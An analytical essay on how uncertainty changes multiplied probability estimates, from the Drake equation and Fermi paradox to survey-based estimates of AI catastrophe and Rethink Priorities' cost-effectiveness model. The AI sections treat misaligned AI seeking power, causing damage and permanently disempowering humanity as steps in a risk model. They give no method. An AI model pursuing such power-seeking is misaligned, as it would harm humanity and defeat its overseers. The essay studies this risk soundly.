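For the second method, Sandberg and colleagues chose distributions to reflect scientific uncertainty about each factor. Six of the seven are log-uniform, so every order of magnitude within the range is equally probable. The last column is calculated from the ranges.

| Factor | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 21.5 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.391 |
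| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.391 |
| Share of habitable planets on which life begins | Not log-uniform (see below) | 0.5 |
| Share of those on which intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 | 0.145 |
| Share of those that send signals | 0.01 to 1 | 0.215 |
| Years for which they send them | 100 to 10 billion | 543 million |

Multiplying the means of the factors gives about 28 million civilisations. The simulation's mean was similar, at 27 million, but its median was 0.32. The simulation gave a 52% chance that *N* is below 1 in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

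Most of this comes from the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues start with the expected number of times life begins on a habitable planet, which is the rate per unit of volume and time multiplied by the available volume and time. If this number is *x*, the chance that life begins at least once is 1 − e^-*x*. They give *x* a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

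They defend such a wide spread by pointing to how little anyone knows about the chemistry. Life could begin in a whole ocean or in pockets of brine in floating ice, and those volumes differ by more than 20 orders of magnitude. The rate is even more uncertain. If life requires a long chain of molecules to come together in the right order by chance, each extra link makes it many times rarer, and the plausible rates span 100 orders of magnitude or more. But if there is an easy chemical route, life might begin in almost any suitable puddle.

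With a spread this wide, the factor is almost always close to 0 or 1. There is about a 50% chance that life begins on practically every habitable planet, a 42% chance that it begins on fewer than one in ten billion, and only about a 3% chance that the fraction is between 0.1% and 99.9%. The model is therefore close to Alexander's coin. If life begins easily, the other six factors bring *N* below 1 about 10% of the time. If it does not, *N* is below 1 about 94% of the time, and the average of the two is 52%.

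The 38% figure for the observable universe depends on this factor even more. If life began on every habitable planet and the other six factors all took their lowest values, *N* would be 10^-5, which is still 100,000 times too high for humanity to be alone in the observable universe. The whole 38% therefore comes from the possibility that life hardly ever begins. When Sandberg and colleagues instead set the other six factors to their most optimistic values, the chance that *N* is below 1 in the galaxy was still 41%, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe was 32%.

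### How much doubt about the origin of life is reasonable

The obvious objection is that the authors chose the distribution that produces their result. They took the ranges for most other factors roughly from the literature, but built this one from a chemical argument in which the figure of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement. Changing it shows how much depends on it:

| Share of habitable planets on which life begins | *N* below 1 in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
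|---|---|---|
| Spread of 50 orders of magnitude in *x* | 52% | 38% |
| Spread of 10 orders of magnitude in *x* | 41% | 10% |
| Log-uniform from 1% to 100% | 20% | 0% |

The conclusion about the galaxy is fairly robust, since even in the last row there is a one-in-five chance that *N* is below 1. The conclusion about the observable universe is fragile, because it depends on taking seriously values of this factor many orders of magnitude below 1%.

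Whether life's early appearance on Earth rules out such values depends on the prior. Lineweaver and Davis argued in 2002 that life should have taken longer to appear if it were hard to start, and concluded with 95% confidence that it begins on at least 13% of planets like the Earth. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before considering any evidence. That prior amounts to being 95% sure that the probability is above 5%, and 99.9% sure that it is above 0.1%. The evidence from the Earth then raised the lower limit only from 5% to 13%. The 2008 paper recommends a prior that also leaves the order of magnitude open, which makes a single early success much weaker evidence against very small probabilities.

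Life's early start on Earth may not be good evidence that life starts easily. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have had time to produce observers. Those observers would then see an early start on their own planet however rare life is.

Critics also doubt the comparison with molecules assembling by chance, since unknown catalysts could have made the first steps much faster. That is possible, but the distribution already assigns about half its probability to life being nearly inevitable, so the possibility alone doesn't restore the paradox. Critics would need a reason to discard most of the other half, such as a laboratory demonstration of a short self-copying molecule that forms readily.

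### The choice of factors

Another complaint is that the form of the equation makes it easy to reach a tiny product. Four of Drake's seven factors are shares, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, and the more such factors an estimate includes, the easier it is for the product to become tiny. Suppose an estimator thinks the share of planets with life that develop intelligence is log-uniform between 1% and 100%. The estimator then splits this into two steps, complex life and intelligence, and out of habit gives each the same distribution. The median estimate falls from 10% to 1%, although the estimator has learned nothing new.

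The remedy is to check that the product of the new factors still matches what the estimator believes about the original one, which is difficult when there are many. *Astrobiology*, an article that applies Maccone's method, divides the seven factors into 49 on the grounds that the central limit theorem works better with more of them. The lognormal may well fit better, but the answer now depends on 49 judgements, and a slight bias shared by all of them would compound. If each estimate were 10% too low, the product would be too low by a factor of 175.

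The equation also leaves out possibilities that would raise *N*. Life might exist on moons as well as planets, begin several times on the same planet, or travel between planets on meteorites, and civilisations might settle other stars. Sandberg and colleagues' result for the galaxy would hold despite many such additions, because multiplying *N* by 1,000 to allow for them would still leave a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion. Spread between stars is harder to dismiss, because life that began only once could then fill a galaxy.

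Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, leave out the biological factors because they consider them too uncertain. The inputs to their simulation are how often civilisations appear, how long they last, and how far their signals can travel. For most settings of these inputs, decades of listening have little chance of detecting a signal, so hearing nothing could be compatible with the existence of other civilisations. But the simulation cannot estimate how many civilisations there are, because it assumes the rate at which they appear.

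### What a silent sky changes, and whether factors are correlated

The 52% is the probability someone should assign before considering that we have seen no aliens. Sandberg and colleagues calculated how far different kinds of evidence should raise it. An unsuccessful search of about 1,000 stars raises it only to about 53%. A survey that found no galaxies re-engineered on a vast scale raises it to 66%. Someone who thinks an early civilisation would probably have settled the whole Milky Way by now should raise it to 99.6%.

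In the same calculation, seeing no sign of other civilisations mostly lowers the factors that were most uncertain to begin with, so the estimate for the origin of life falls a great deal and the estimate for how long civilisations last falls only slightly. This bears on the Great Filter, an older worry that some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely unlikely. Humanity's prospects are poor if that step is still ahead, but in Sandberg and colleagues' model it probably lies in the past.

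That inference assumes that the factors are independent. Two years earlier, Verendel and Häggström (2016), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had examined a related argument by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom that finding alien life would be bad news, because it would suggest that the unlikely step is still to come. Verendel and Häggström used two probabilities: that a planet produces a civilisation like today's, and that such a civilisation goes on to become visible across the universe. Whether the argument worked depended critically on the prior distribution. For instance, someone who thinks the two probabilities tend to be high or low together has to revise both when evidence bears on either.

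Sandberg and colleagues reply that Drake divided the process into steps that are naturally close to independent, and that correlations are unlikely to overturn their result. Their own check with optimistic values supports them on the chance of an empty galaxy. With the other six factors at their maximum, a product of 10^12, they found a 41% chance that *N* is below 1. The product cannot exceed that maximum, however the six factors are correlated with each other or with the origin of life, so the chance is at least 41%. The check gives no such guarantee for their conclusion about how long civilisations last.

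### Counting observers

Some readers of Slate Star Codex raised an objection that better data on chemistry could not settle. If some possible universes contain many civilisations and others contain one, most observers live in the crowded ones. On one view, people should therefore start out favouring universes with many observers. In Alexander's example, a coin that lands heads produces 10 billion civilisations in addition to humanity. On this view, a human should be almost certain that the coin landed heads, and the absence of aliens would again be very surprising.

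Sandberg and colleagues did not weight universes in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether to do so, partly because the rule makes people nearly certain that the universe is enormous before they look at it. Anyone who accepts the rule has to apply it to the whole distribution of *N*, so the rule gives no reason to return to point estimates.

Other critics doubt that anyone had made the mistake. Hardly any astronomer multiplied seven guesses, got a million civilisations and concluded that an empty galaxy was impossible. When the silence became a serious topic in the 1970s, many concluded that one of the factors must be smaller than they had thought, which is roughly what the full distributions imply. The recalculation could not show whether life is rare, or why, but it did show that the silence required no special explanation, because existing doubts about the origin of life already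 made an empty galaxy about as likely as not.

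## The same recalculation applied to the risk of AI catastrophe

The health economist Alex Bates applied Sandberg and colleagues' method to the probability of an AI catastrophe, the first factor in most estimates of AI risk reduction. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, puts the risk at about 1.6%. Multiplying averages of the same survey answers, with no allowance for uncertainty, had given 18.7%. The fall comes from the kind of average Bates used, not from allowing for uncertainty. Using ordinary means throughout gives about 9.7%, with or without simulating the uncertainty. If allowing for uncertainty did cut the risk as much as Bates's figures suggest, most estimates of what safety work achieves would be about ten times too high.

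### Carlsmith's six steps

Sandberg and colleagues took their list of factors from the Drake equation. Bates adapted a list from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report that Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy first made public in April 2021. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Here, a system is misaligned if it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

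Carlsmith splits the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a conditional probability, meaning its probability if all the earlier steps have happened. These probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps are closely related, because the probability that A and B both happen is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

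| Step, assuming those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
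| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith thought the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the steps were false. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. He also tried a version with only three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to a similar 4.6%.

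Carlsmith treated the uncertainty informally. Multiplying low values for every step gave about 1%, and multiplying high values gave about 40%. A range made this way is too wide if the steps' values are independent. Random sampling narrowed it somewhat, but Carlsmith warned that his sampling ignored some correlations.

Multiplying the medians in the superforecasters' column gives 0.2%, but the median of their overall answers was 1%. Medians can mislead in a calculation like this because the product of a group's median answers to the parts need not equal its median answer to the whole question, even if every member multiplies correctly.

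### Bates's survey

Bates searched two forums for models of AI catastrophe that gave a probability for each step, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it that gave the reviewers' own probabilities. These did not quite suit the contest Bates was entering, which was run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and would have treated a figure below 3% as a major change.

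Bates therefore surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Of the 42 people who replied, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone had invented AGI, so the survey left out Carlsmith's first step and his 2070 deadline. It also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AGI to cause.

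| Step, assuming those above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is initially much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
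| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Most of the gap between the experts and the full group comes from the fifth step, whether people could contain an AI that was already trying to take over.

These figures reflect the beliefs of a few dozen people in 2022. They chose to answer a survey about AI risk on forums where many people worry about it, and Bates accepts that any bias they share also biases the result. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in about a year, so the same people might answer quite differently now. Other groups have given different answers. Good Judgment's superforecasters, for example, estimated a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200,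 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

### Five thousand synthetic estimates

Bates then made 5,000 synthetic estimates as Sandberg and colleagues had, but used survey answers instead of published estimates. With 42 answers per step, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations, most of which match nobody's actual view.

| Result for the 5,000 synthetic estimates | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.65% |
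| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Share with a risk below 3% | just over half |
| Share with a risk above 35% | 7.6% |
| Share with a risk of 50% or more | about 5% |

The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for the headline, averages probabilities after converting them to odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The average of *n* probabilities is the *n*-th root of the product of their odds, converted back into a probability. For 1% and 10% this gives 3.2%, whereas the ordinary mean is 5.5%.

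Many synthetic estimates are low because a single low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can make up for it. Bates gives the example of a model with six steps that would each typically have a probability of 60%, for a product of 4.7%. If one step is instead 10% and another is 100%, the product falls to 1.3%. The earlier plan with six conditions had the same asymmetry.

Mixing answers from different people puts low answers into a larger share of the estimates. Only 10 of the 42 respondents gave any answer below 10%, but more than a third of the synthetic estimates should contain at least one such answer. This matters if people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others, because random mixing removes that correlation.

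### What the checks establish

To check that the method itself did not produce low risks, Bates took Carlsmith's original figures and varied each by at most 1%. The simulation returned almost exactly Carlsmith's 5%. Bates concluded that the skew appears only when the inputs are very uncertain, which is correct for the shape of the distribution. But if the variations had been much larger, the ordinary mean would still have been 5%, provided that they were independent and centred on Carlsmith's figures, while the median and the geometric mean of odds would have fallen.

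To address the objection that anyone can make a product small by adding steps, Bates also merged steps that arguably belong together, leaving four. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Merging two steps removes some of the most extreme products, but the merged step is more likely to be low because a low answer to either part makes it low.

The share of synthetic estimates below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40% when the recalculation used only the experts' answers, or a version of the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers adjusted to match the Future Fund's 15%. The skew is evidently not limited to one set of answers.

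The 1.6% estimate is much less robust. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. After trimming, only the answers about containing a hostile AI still differed by an order of magnitude. The 1.6% therefore depended heavily on a few very low answers, and we can't tell from the survey whether those came from insight, haste or a misread question.

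### Why 18.7% became 9.65%

The simulation picks the answer to each step independently, so by the rule for multiplying means, the mean of the synthetic estimates should equal the product of the six mean answers, apart from chance error. But the figures in the survey table multiply to 18.7%, and the simulation's mean was 9.65%.

The rule holds, but each figure in the survey table is a geometric mean of odds, not an ordinary mean. When a commenter asked about this, Bates multiplied the six ordinary means instead and got 9.74%. The remaining difference from 9.65% is no larger than expected by chance with 5,000 draws.

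For steps that most respondents think likely, the geometric mean of odds tends to be higher than the ordinary mean, because it gives great weight to differences between probabilities close to 100%. Suppose three people answer 50%, 99% and 99.99%. The ordinary mean is 83%. Their odds are 1, 99 and 9,999, which have a geometric mean of about 100, or a probability of 99%, so the person who answered 50% has almost no effect on the result.

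The odds for a probability of 100% are infinite, so Bates changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%. But Bates left answers of 99.9% unchanged, so anyone who wrote 99.9% counted as about ten times as confident, measured in odds, as someone who wrote 100%.

After the multiplication, the same average has the opposite effect. Most of the synthetic estimates are small, and differences between small probabilities now get the extra weight, which drags the average down. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore has two parts:

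| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step by ordinary mean, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Multiply random answers, then take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply random answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

A small example shows the same effect without survey data. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds both put each step at 50%, so the point estimate is 25%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary mean is still 25%, but their geometric mean of odds is 12.5%, half the point estimate, even though the assumptions about each step are the same.

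The geometric mean of odds behaves this way because the odds of a joint event are not the product of the odds of its parts. Geometric means of probabilities do multiply exactly, because the logarithms of the probabilities add, but they have other problems.

### Which average gives the chance of catastrophe

A commenter on Bates's essay argued against geometric averaging with an example in which a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to toss. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, the ordinary mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean for tails is the same, so the chances of heads and tails would add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

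Bates, however, used the geometric mean of odds, which does give 50% here because 99% and 1% are symmetric around 50%. It gives the wrong answer when the probabilities aren't symmetric. In another of the commenter's examples, a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean of these is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%.

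Suppose the player is now offered a bet that wins $80 or loses $20. At a 25% chance of winning, the bet is worth $5 on average. Someone who believed the chance was 9% would expect to lose $11 and would refuse. If many players each faced a freshly chosen second coin, about a quarter of them would win, and those who accepted the bet would make money as a group.

The same reasoning applies to the synthetic estimates if each one describes a world that might be ours, which is how Bates presents them. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeds 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the overall probability of catastrophe. That is more than the headline estimate of 1.6%, even before counting the other 92.4% of worlds. Anyone who accepts this distribution should put the probability of catastrophe at 9.65%.

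The difference matters for any project whose benefit is proportional to the risk. A programme certain to remove a thousandth of the risk would avert about 97 microdooms in expectation if the risk is 9.65%, but only 16 if it is 1.6%. A funder who used the headline figure of 1.6% would therefore undervalue the programme by a factor of six.

Bates defended the headline only mildly, calling the preference for the geometric mean of odds a weak one. But the essay also claims that the actual risk is almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts think. That claim depends on the 1.6% figure and does not follow from the finding that just over half the synthetic estimates are below 3%.

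### Pooling people's forecasts

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the task is to combine several forecasters' views. Its supporters cite two large comparisons on past forecasts in which it beat both the ordinary mean and the median. It also stops one forecaster from dominating the result. If nine forecasters say one in a million and a tenth says 50%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, whatever reasons the other nine had.

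A more theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasters pool their views before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, and both then learn something that doubles the odds. Their new probabilities are 2% and 66.7%. The geometric mean of odds gives 16.7% in either order. The ordinary mean gives 40.6% if they pool first and 34.3% if they update first.

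This is less damaging to the ordinary mean than it looks, because the second calculation still gives the two forecasters equal weight even though the evidence fitted the second forecaster's view better. If exactly one of them is right, the evidence should also raise the second forecaster's weight from 50% to about 60%. With those weights, the ordinary mean is 40.6% in both orders.

The choice between the ordinary mean and the geometric mean depends on what the numbers represent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone with no knowledge of a subject who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and cannot tell which to trust. If one expert is right and the other is wrong, the ordinary mean of 5.5% is correct. If both have looked at overlapping evidence and each has noticed something the other missed, a geometric mean may predict better. Even some supporters of the geometric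 mean of odds recommend the ordinary mean for models whose assumptions cannot all be true.

Geometric pooling is also clearly dangerous in some cases. If one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in ten trillion, the geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, which makes the house seem safe to sleep in. But nobody should sleep there without a strong reason to dismiss the first surveyor's estimate.

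Even if Bates was pooling forecasters, the synthetic estimates were the wrong thing to pool, because they are not anyone's forecasts. The obvious choice is each respondent's overall probability. The geometric mean of odds for these probabilities is 23.2% using the answers respondents gave when asked directly, and about 2.3% using the product of each respondent's six answers about the steps. Both figures use the same kind of average, so the tenfold gap reflects a conflict between what respondents said about the steps and what they said about the whole, which no choice of average can resolve.

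### What the spread represents

Bates mainly argued for looking at the whole distribution, whatever average one prefers. A retailer who learns that people have 1.97 legs on average should not sell trousers with 1.97 legs. In a reply to critics, Bates compared AI risk to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that an electrician named Smith did bad work in the area. Houses that Smith wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and all others have a 1% chance. The 10% was a fair summary, and it implies about an 18% chance that Smith wired this house. But the best response to a 50% risk is to replace the wiring, and the best response to a 1% risk is to do very little, so the owner would benefit from finding out who did the work.

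This is a good argument when a decision can wait for better information, but it doesn't change the chance of a fire in the meantime. An insurer who knew only what the owner knows would still charge for a 10% risk.

The house example also depends on a division into cases that corresponds to something real. Smith either wired the house or did not. It is less clear what separates the survey's low-risk worlds from its high-risk ones. The same overall risk can be divided in many ways, as another of the commenter's examples shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns:

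| Possible description | Share of cases with a risk below 3% |
|---|---|
| Equal chances of a 9.9% and a 10.1% risk | 0% |
| Equal chances of a 1% and a 19% risk | 50% |
| A 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk | 90% |

All three descriptions can be true of the same urns, depending on how many draws one treats as settled. To say that we probably live in a low-risk world, one must first say which facts define a world. For example, a world could be defined by how hard alignment is, with people's future decisions left open.

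The survey did not ask respondents how uncertain they were about their own answers. Two respondents might both answer 50% for different reasons. One believes that alignment is moderately difficult and the outcome is a toss-up. The other thinks it is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly impossible, with a 99% risk. Their answers are identical in the data, although their distributions are very different. If all 42 respondents had answered 50% for every step, the simulation would have shown no spread, even if every one of them held the second view. The simulation measures how much people disagree, which may be wider or narrower than the uncertainty that any of them ought to have. Some respondents told Bates that a single number could not express their view.

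Bates argued that the respondents erred by giving single probabilities without their uncertainty. But a considered answer of 60% is already a mean, and replacing it with a distribution that has the same mean adds detail without lowering the risk.

### Where the comparison with the Drake equation fails

The Drake equation's product is an expected number of civilisations, *N*, but the puzzle is about the chance that there are none. That chance falls steeply as *N* rises, which is why the mean of *N* was such a poor guide to it.

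In Carlsmith's model, the product is already the probability of catastrophe, so there is no further function to apply to it. The overall probability of an event is the mean of its probabilities in each possible world, weighted by how likely each world is to be ours. Uncertainty about a probability therefore changes the overall probability only if it changes that mean.

Bates quoted Alexander's example of a coin that decides whether aliens exist, and a commenter adapted it to AI. If God tosses a coin to set the risk of extinction at either 3% or 33%, people who have not seen the result face a risk of 18%, the mean of the two. In this case, the mean is the right figure for someone who wants to know how likely extinction is.

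The uncertainty is also far smaller for AI risk than for the Drake equation. In Bates's simulation, the mean risk is a little over three times the median, while in Sandberg and colleagues' own model, the mean number of civilisations was more than 80 million times the median. Bates acknowledged that the AI result stays within an order of magnitude of most earlier estimates, whereas the Drake result overturned what came before it.

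The analogy does work for some other questions about AI. Bates notes that the survey model assumes that only one AGI ever matters, although containing one system may not help anyone contain the next. Suppose that ten systems appear one after another, and each has the same unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, either 1% or 19% with equal probability. The average risk for a single system is 10%. Using 10% as a point estimate for all ten gives a 65% chance of at least one catastrophe. Calculating the two cases separately gives 10% and 88%, for an average of 49%. The uncertainty lowers the answer for the same reason as in the Drake equation. The chance of getting through all ten safely is a curved function of the shared risk, so averaging that chance over the two cases gives a higher result than calculating it from the average risk.

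## When rare extreme values make up most of the mean

In Bates's simulation, the 7.6% of synthetic estimates with a risk above 35% contributed more than a quarter of the mean. The illustrative programme's mean depends far more on the highest values. If the programme's three factors are independent lognormals, the top 1% of draws contribute 54% of the mean of 18.9 microdooms, the top 10% contribute 87%, and the bottom half contribute less than 1%.

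The programme has a 1% chance of an effect above 282 microdooms, and these outcomes account for more than half of its expected effect. The mean of the other 99% of draws is 8.8 microdooms.

### Where the mean comes from

On a logarithmic scale, the product follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ = 2.42. A draw that lies *u* standard deviations above the median has a value of e^(σ*u*) times the median, and its contribution to the mean is that value multiplied by its probability. The height of a bell curve is proportional to e^(−*u*²/2), and

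−*u*²/2 + σ*u* = −(*u* − σ)²/2 + σ²/2

so the contributions form another bell curve of the same width, with its centre σ standard deviations higher. The leftover term, e^(σ²/2), is the ratio of the mean to the median. If the top fraction *p* of draws begins *z* standard deviations above the median, its share of the mean is the part of the shifted curve that lies above *z*:

share of the mean = Φ(σ − *z*)

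Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For the top 1%, *z* is 2.33, and Φ(2.42 − 2.33) is 0.54. Economists use the same formula to describe inequality. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) states it for the bottom of the distribution instead of the top, as the share of all income that goes to the poorest part of a population with lognormal incomes.

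The concentration depends only on σ, so it grows with every factor an estimator adds. In the following table, each factor is as uncertain as those in the illustrative programme.

| Factors | σ | Share of the mean in the top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 55% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 2.42 | 87% | 54% | 25% |
| 10 | 4.43 | 99.9% | 98% | 91% |

A product can be extreme even when none of its factors is. Half of the programme's mean comes from draws above 357 microdooms, which make up 0.8% of all draws. The product reaches 357 if each factor is about seven times its median, which means a 35% probability of catastrophe, a 14% avoidable share, and a programme that removes 0.7% of that share. Each of these values lies inside its 90% interval. Someone checking the mean should spend more time on whether this combination is believable than on whether the medians are right.

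The mean of the product is sensitive to where each factor's distribution is cut off. Discarding the top 5% of each distribution lowers the mean from 18.9 to 4.7 microdooms. Capping the factors at 100%, which they cannot logically exceed, has a smaller effect, and the top 1% of draws still contribute about half of the mean.

### What concentration costs in a simulation

The typical relative error in the programme's simulated mean is 18.9 divided by the square root of the number of draws, so getting it down to 1% takes about 3.6 million draws. The table below compares the error for shorter runs with the share of the mean that comes from the rarest draws.

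| Draws | Typical error in the mean | Share of the mean held by the top 1/*n* of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 1% |

The last column helps explain the errors. A run of *n* draws contains, on average, one draw from the top 1/*n* of the distribution. A run of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no draws from the top 0.1%, in which case its mean will be about 25% too low on average. If it contains two or three, the mean will usually be too high.

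Capping the factors at 100% helps more here than it did with the concentration. It lowers the ratio of standard deviation to mean from 18.9 to 10.6, so 1.1 million draws are enough for an error of 1%.

Rare yes-or-no events cause the same problem. *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) uses random draws to estimate the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −4.5, which is about 3.4 in a million. The estimate was exactly zero with up to 100,000 draws, and nonzero but still poor with a million or more. Someone who did not already know the answer could easily have mistaken the repeated zeros for a stable result.

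### Rethink Priorities' model

Rethink Priorities ran into this problem with a model it released in 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The model gives its results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Users choose a distribution for each input, and the model makes 150,000 draws from each, treating the inputs as independent.

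It also draws chance events at random. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, the model records a zero in about 30% of the draws instead of reducing every result by 30%, so users can see how likely the money is to achieve nothing. A project to reduce existential risk changes the danger for a few decades at most. In the great majority of draws it makes no difference, because no catastrophe was coming or because one happened anyway. In a few draws the project saves humanity, and the model credits it with all the years of life that follow. In others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

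The default settings for a large project on AI misalignment are as follows.

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Cost | $8 billion to $20 billion |
| Chance of no effect | 97.3% |
| Chance of lowering the risk | 1.9% |
| Chance of raising the risk | 0.8% |
| Size of the harm if it backfires | 30% of the size of the benefit if it works |

These chance events give the result a standard deviation 8.4 times its mean, and that figure excludes uncertainty about how large the benefit would be and how many people would ever live.

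Commenters questioned the model's defaults. Michael St Jules asked why the large project was more likely to have no effect than the small one, which has a 96.4% chance of having none, and Rethink Priorities agreed that it should probably be the other way round. Sempere thought $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. Derek Shiller, who introduced the model in *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, answered that extra money may be of little use, because if alignment is too hard, no amount will solve it, and if it is easy, somebody will solve it anyway. He accepted that a higher chance of having some effect, with a lower chance of that effect being good, was also plausible. He asked users to put very little trust in the defaults, which the team had been unable to agree on.

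In a comment on Rethink Priorities' post, Grilo reported that with those defaults, the small misalignment project averted about 1,700 DALYs per $1,000 and the large one about 1,600. A campaign for cage-free hens averted about 700, and the level GiveWell requires of a charity was 21. Grilo warned that the figures for existential risk varied between runs and were reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

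When users allow for a long future, even the sign of the estimated value becomes unreliable. Rethink Priorities found that the expected value of a risk-reduction project swung between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 draws to the next, and settled only after billions of draws. This is unsurprising, because a project that lowers the risk by 55 in a million, the upper end of the default range for the small misalignment project, would prevent a catastrophe in only about eight of 150,000 draws. The values of those eight would vary widely with how long humanity then lasts and how far it spreads, so one of them might make up nearly the whole total. With the large project's defaults, the project causes extinction in about one in nine of the draws in which it decides humanity's fate. If the most extreme draw in a run is one of those, the project appears to do enormous harm.

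With these inputs, such a project is good on average, because it is more likely to help than to backfire and the help is larger than the harm. A run of 150,000 draws is too small to show this, so the swings don't indicate whether the project is good or bad on average.

Rethink Priorities was more surprised to find the same concentration in less speculative projects. Some results that were too rare and extreme to fit on the model's charts could still account for a large percentage of the expected value.

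### Speed, time and the thousand-year limit

The value of preventing extinction depends most on how long humanity's successors last and how fast they spread through space. Rethink Priorities assumes that they eventually expand at a constant speed in every direction. The distance they cover is speed times time, and the volume they occupy grows with the cube of that distance. If each unit of volume supports the same number of people, the total number of years lived grows with the cube of the speed and the fourth power of the time. Doubling the speed therefore gives eight times as many years of life, and doubling the time gives sixteen times as many. Doubling the value of each life only doubles the total value.

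Raising an uncertain quantity to a higher power widens its distribution very quickly. Suppose the speed of expansion is lognormal and uncertain by a factor of ten either way, like the factors in the illustrative programme. Its cube is then uncertain by a factor of 1,000 either way, and the top 1% of draws account for 97% of the cube's mean. The speed of light limits the speed of expansion, but if the median speed is low enough, most of this spread can fall below that limit.

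By default, the model avoids the problem by stopping after 1,000 years and limiting the population to what the Earth can support. St Jules thought 1,000 years was far too short for people who care about the distant future, and several times too long for those who justify the work by its effects on people alive today and their near descendants. Rethink Priorities called it a compromise. With this limit, much of the value of the model's projects on pandemics and natural disasters comes from preventing catastrophes that humanity would survive. Preventing them would account for very little of the value if the model covered millions of years.

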